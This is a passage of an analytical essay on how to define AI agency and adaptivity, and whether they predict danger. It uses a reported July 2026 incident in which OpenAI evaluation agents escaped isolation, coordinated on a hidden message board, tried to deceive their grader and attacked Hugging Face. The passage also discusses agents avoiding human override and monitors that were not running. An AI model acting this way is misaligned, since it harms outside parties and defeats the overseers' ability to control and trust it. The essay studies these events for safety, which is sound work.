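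### Which outcomes a system responds to

The experiments behind these definitions are small. Richens and Everitt recovered causal graphs from decisions in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables. Richens and colleagues used an environment with 20 states and five possible actions. They recovered its probabilities fairly accurately even though the agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. Kenton and colleagues worked through examples on paper.

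None of this work tests a large language model. Richens and Everitt mention a study in which other researchers trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When those researchers altered the model's internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training. This suggests that the model used a representation of the game, but not that it had a goal. The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 show that leading models can adjust to unfamiliar controls. But its games differ from one another in many ways at once, whereas a causal test would change only what one action does.

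Such a test would be fairly easy to run on an agent in a simulated office, because software can redirect any of the agent's commands. Knowing only whether the agent passes would not reveal much about how dangerous it is, because the mouse passes and is harmless, while a missile with a frozen guidance program may fail the test. Knowing which parts of its surroundings the agent adapts to would be more useful.

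Kenton and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends videos or articles, which might push people towards extreme views because their clicks then become easier to predict. Earlier researchers had suggested rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, and their diagram showed no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model, then the rewards, then the system's policy. Adding mechanisms to the diagram shows this path, which the ordinary diagram omits.

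They also analyse a system whose actions a person can override. A capable system will generally choose differently if it knows when the person is likely to step in. This may be harmless, as when an office agent asks for approval early to save time, or it may mean that the agent is avoiding the commands that a person checks. Testers could find out by varying which commands need approval while keeping the task the same, and observing what the agent does instead.

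## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026

Nobody has run the causal test on a large group of capable agents, but an accident in July 2026 showed how such agents can behave when they can't complete their tasks. During a security evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These agents were adaptive in some senses and they did harm, so they are a good case for asking whether systems judged adaptive are more likely to be dangerous.

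### What the agents did

Two accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and an independent account by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and analysed the records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they mark where it removed anything important.

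About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. Many of these tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

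Agents in training had been leaving one another notes on a message board since May. In early July their activity crashed a service inside OpenAI. Rebuilding the service erased the notes, and the people in charge of the repair didn't know the message board existed. By the evening of 8 July, agents in the new evaluation had set up another board.

Within hours the agents had worked out the correct answer to every task without solving any of them. Submitting those answers would have earned full marks, since OpenAI wasn't checking how the agents got them. But the agents had read a paper about the evaluation and concluded that a grader would check this, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Most of the agents on the board stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging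 Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

### What the investigators concluded about motive

Motive here means what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not fully record what caused their behaviour. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a later paper, calls the motive contested. Hugging Face's investigators thought an agent had gone there to find the answers. Wijk and colleagues emphasise curiosity about the grader, and OpenAI describes a failed attempt to game it. These accounts are compatible, since an agent could want both the answers and the grader's rules.

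Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the grader, 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The main motive was information about the grader for roughly 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. These figures are less reliable than they look because a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

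OpenAI traces some of the behaviour to training. During one training run, agents searched their surroundings for hidden files and evaluation code more and more often, and were rewarded for it. The company also thinks that agents that had learned to work in teams kept collaborating on tasks they were supposed to do alone. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a small reproduction, provides what it calls crude evidence for this. Agents contacted one another much more often when the researchers added a sentence telling them that they had been trained to collaborate.

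### Applying the definitions

The agents clearly fail a definition based on self-production. OpenAI trained their weights, started their runs and supplied their computers, and the agents' activity did not continually remake any of these. The message board is a slightly better candidate, because it outlasted many of its users. After 13 July, new agents found it and adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had devised. But the new agents, like the earlier ones, came from OpenAI's evaluation runs and were not produced by the board.

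Regulation requires an agent to have limits of its own. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, used up its computing budget or crashed. Some agents took precautions, such as saving their notes on the board in case of a restart. Others deliberately risked their runs to get information for the group. One went ahead with a test after another agent asked whether it accepted "permadeath". A second promised to run a similar test, tried to put it off for two hours and then apparently ran it.

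The sacrifices are only weak evidence against the idea that the agents were mainly trying to keep themselves running, because many of the volunteers had little budget left or believed they had already forfeited their score. They also don't rule out regulation by the group, since an individual's death can protect a group, as when a honeybee dies after stinging a mammal that threatens its colony. Comparing the message board to a colony would require evidence that the sacrifices helped keep the board going, but they mostly provided information about how to cheat. The reports therefore support the conclusion that the single agent showed no regulation, while extending that conclusion to the group is an inference.

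The agents do not meet the Darwinian definition either, because they had no offspring. Some habits did spread among them, however. Wijk and colleagues report that two agents independently invented a personal inbox on the board. Nobody wrote to the first inbox, but the second received messages, and other agents copied the idea. One copy eventually held 124 entries. Calling this cultural evolution is an inference from their report, and four days is very little time to see the continual new solutions that Bedau requires.

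By ordinary standards, the agents did well in a new environment. They broke into unfamiliar systems through previously unknown flaws, divided up the work, and corrected some of their mistakes. When their virtual computers began restarting without explanation, they first blamed a shortage of memory, then dropped the theory when restarts happened even when memory was not short. After one agent tried to force a restart and never came back, the others posted warnings against repeating the test. Each agent showed flexible response rather than learning, since its weights presumably stayed fixed, but the group learned because the warnings remained for agents that arrived later.

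Legg and Hutter's formula would give a different result, because it counts only reward. Suppose two agents have the same correct answer. One submits it at once and scores 1. The other spends three days attacking another company, but its run ends before it can submit anything, so it scores 0. In this environment, the harmless agent counts as more intelligent. Under Wang's definition, the attacker might count as more intelligent, because it did a great deal with poor information. Neither definition measures the effect on Hugging Face.

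The agents would probably pass the causal test, but this too is an inference, because nobody experimentally varied the effects of their actions. Hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face within hours of learning that another agent had found a way in, and one coordinator stopped pursuing the attack when it turned up no connection with its own task. A system whose choices depend on what its actions achieve would behave this way. An experiment to test this would have to let the agents find out about the change in effects. If OpenAI had secretly altered the real grader during the evaluation, the agents would have behaved the same way, because they were responding to a grader they had only read about and their runs ended before they could see a score.

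### A harmless adapter and a harmful worm

The slime mould *Physarum* is harmless, yet it does better than these agents on most of the definitions. It makes its own body, regulates itself, belongs to an evolving lineage and finds its way round barriers.

NotPetya, a computer worm that the US and British governments attribute to the Russian military, is the opposite case. It spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and made computers unusable at companies around the world. The White House assessed the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya copied itself exactly, did not learn and had no limits of its own. It had several built-in ways of spreading and used whichever worked, which made it about as flexible as a thermostat.

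So high adaptivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face also allows a closer comparison, between agents that ran on the same model. A few of those that found the message board refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". After the incident, OpenAI measured how often the model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. Its ability to adapt to a new situation presumably fell far less, if at all. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) responds to the incident by asking what the same kind of agents would do if people deliberately gave them a worthwhile problem.

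Adaptivity still matters to how dangerous a system is, because it makes the system harder to contain. Once analysts had taken NotPetya apart, they knew what every copy would do, whereas OpenAI's agents found a new route within days after the company closed one in early July. This matters a great deal if a system is already skilled at breaking into things and inclined to do it, but adaptivity isn't evidence of that skill or inclination.

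### Profiles instead of verdicts

Some researchers have given up asking whether a system is an agent and describe it along several scales instead. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Alan Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that make a system more agentic:

- It can reach a goal without anyone specifying how.
- It affects the world without a person in between.
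- It acts as if it were pursuing a particular objective.
- It makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

Chan and colleagues also warn that calling a system agentic should not relieve its builders of responsibility. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made much the same point when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He rejected talk of rogue AI and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found,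 and notes that no court has tested the allegations.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a profile with four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction, and efficacy is how much it can change its environment. Goal complexity is how well it handles goals that it has to break down into smaller ones. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not grade the systems discussed here, but a rough attempt might look like this:

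| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, as the company intended to run them | High | Low | High | High |
| The same agents on 11 July | High | High | High | High |
| *Physarum* | High | Very low | Low | Low |
| NotPetya, once released | High | High | Low | Very low |

The profile explains the contrasts better than any single verdict. NotPetya could do damage without generality because it had so much efficacy, and *Physarum* is harmless because it has almost no efficacy. A regulator could also respond to each column separately, for instance by restricting what a very general system can reach.

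But the first two rows describe the same agents a few days apart. Anyone who filled in the table before the evaluation would have entered a low efficacy, because the agents were supposed to be sealed off. The agents then raised their own efficacy. For a skilled and general system, it is therefore safer to grade efficacy by what the system could affect if a barrier failed. The profile also has no column for what a system is inclined to do, so it would barely reflect the hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured. Nor does it cover the system's surroundings, such as how it is monitored. OpenAI admits that it was not running its usual monitors on this evaluation, and estimates that its current ones would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

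### Self-preservation without life

Defenders of life-based criteria can accept all this and still argue that they have identified a separate risk. Froese and Ziemke's imagined self-maintaining machine would need to protect itself whatever task people gave it, and neither finishing the task nor receiving new instructions would remove that need. No present language model has such a need, so a test for it would at least let people know if engineers ever built a system that did.

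The usual reply is that almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to keep running, as with the agent that had to finish a report by Friday. Sienicki and Sienicki add that such goals can also make resources and freedom of action useful.

The two kinds of self-preservation lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent cares only about how many agents pass the evaluation. It has a 2% chance of passing, but crashing its own run would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would crash, because that adds 3 expected passes and carrying on adds only 0.02. If it had a 50% chance and crashing would help only 20 others, it would protect its run, because carrying on would add 0.5 expected passes and crashing only 0.2. A machine with its own survival at stake would have a reason to carry on in both cases.

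The agents in July behaved more like the first kind. Several ended their runs for the group's benefit, but one that had proposed a risky experiment cancelled it shortly before submitting its answer, because the danger to its own task outweighed what the others would learn. The agent that founded the message board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Switching off the founder would therefore not have stopped its project, a problem that a life-based criterion does not cover.

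The attack shows that agents with nothing of their own at stake can keep a harmful project going for days, though it is not good evidence about long-term goals because each agent had only one test to pass. A life-based test would therefore be a reasonable addition to other safety tests, but exempting systems that fail it from those other tests would be a mistake.

### Why moral status is a different question

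The agents wrote about sacrifice, altruism and what was fair to their peers, which raises the question of whether ending their runs harmed them. That question is about moral status, meaning whether something matters for its own sake, and is largely independent of how dangerous the agents were. Newborn babies have moral status although they threaten nobody, and nobody thinks that deleting NotPetya, malware that did enormous damage, wronged it.

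*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon have moral status. It discusses two possible bases for that status, consciousness and robust agency. Robust agency here means pursuing goals through states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and perhaps also being able to reflect on those states and revise them. The paper doesn't claim that any current system qualifies, and it accepts that philosophers disagree about whether agency without consciousness would be enough.

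Robust agency requires much more than passing the causal test. The price-setting firm passes that test, but few people would say that the firm matters for its own sake. The agents' words about sacrifice are also weak evidence that anything mattered to them, because language models learn from a great deal of human writing about sacrifice and could produce such words either way.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) ties consciousness to life. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that the brain's most basic job is to keep the body alive by predicting and controlling its state, such as its heartbeat and blood chemistry. On his account, emotions and the feeling of being a self grow out of this control, which is continuous with the way each cell maintains itself. A computer that only processes information would then probably not be conscious, however intelligently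 it behaved. The control Seth describes is regulation, and Di Paolo's strict version of regulation would be a sensible place to start looking for consciousness in artificial systems.

A functionalist will object that every being we know to be conscious is alive and also has a complex nervous system, so the known cases can't show which of the two matters. Seth's argument is still a good reason to take metabolism seriously in the debate about consciousness, even though metabolism has turned out to be a poor guide to danger. If he is right, the agents that broke into Hugging Face felt nothing, which made them no easier to stop.

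The two kinds of test also differ in who a mistake can harm. Other people may get hurt if a safety test wrongly clears a system, while a test of moral status that wrongly dismisses a system harms the system itself. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, which was a sensible precaution whether or not the model has any moral status. If it does, storing the weights is presumably better than deleting them, but we can't tell whether it does from a record of how the agents attacked another company.
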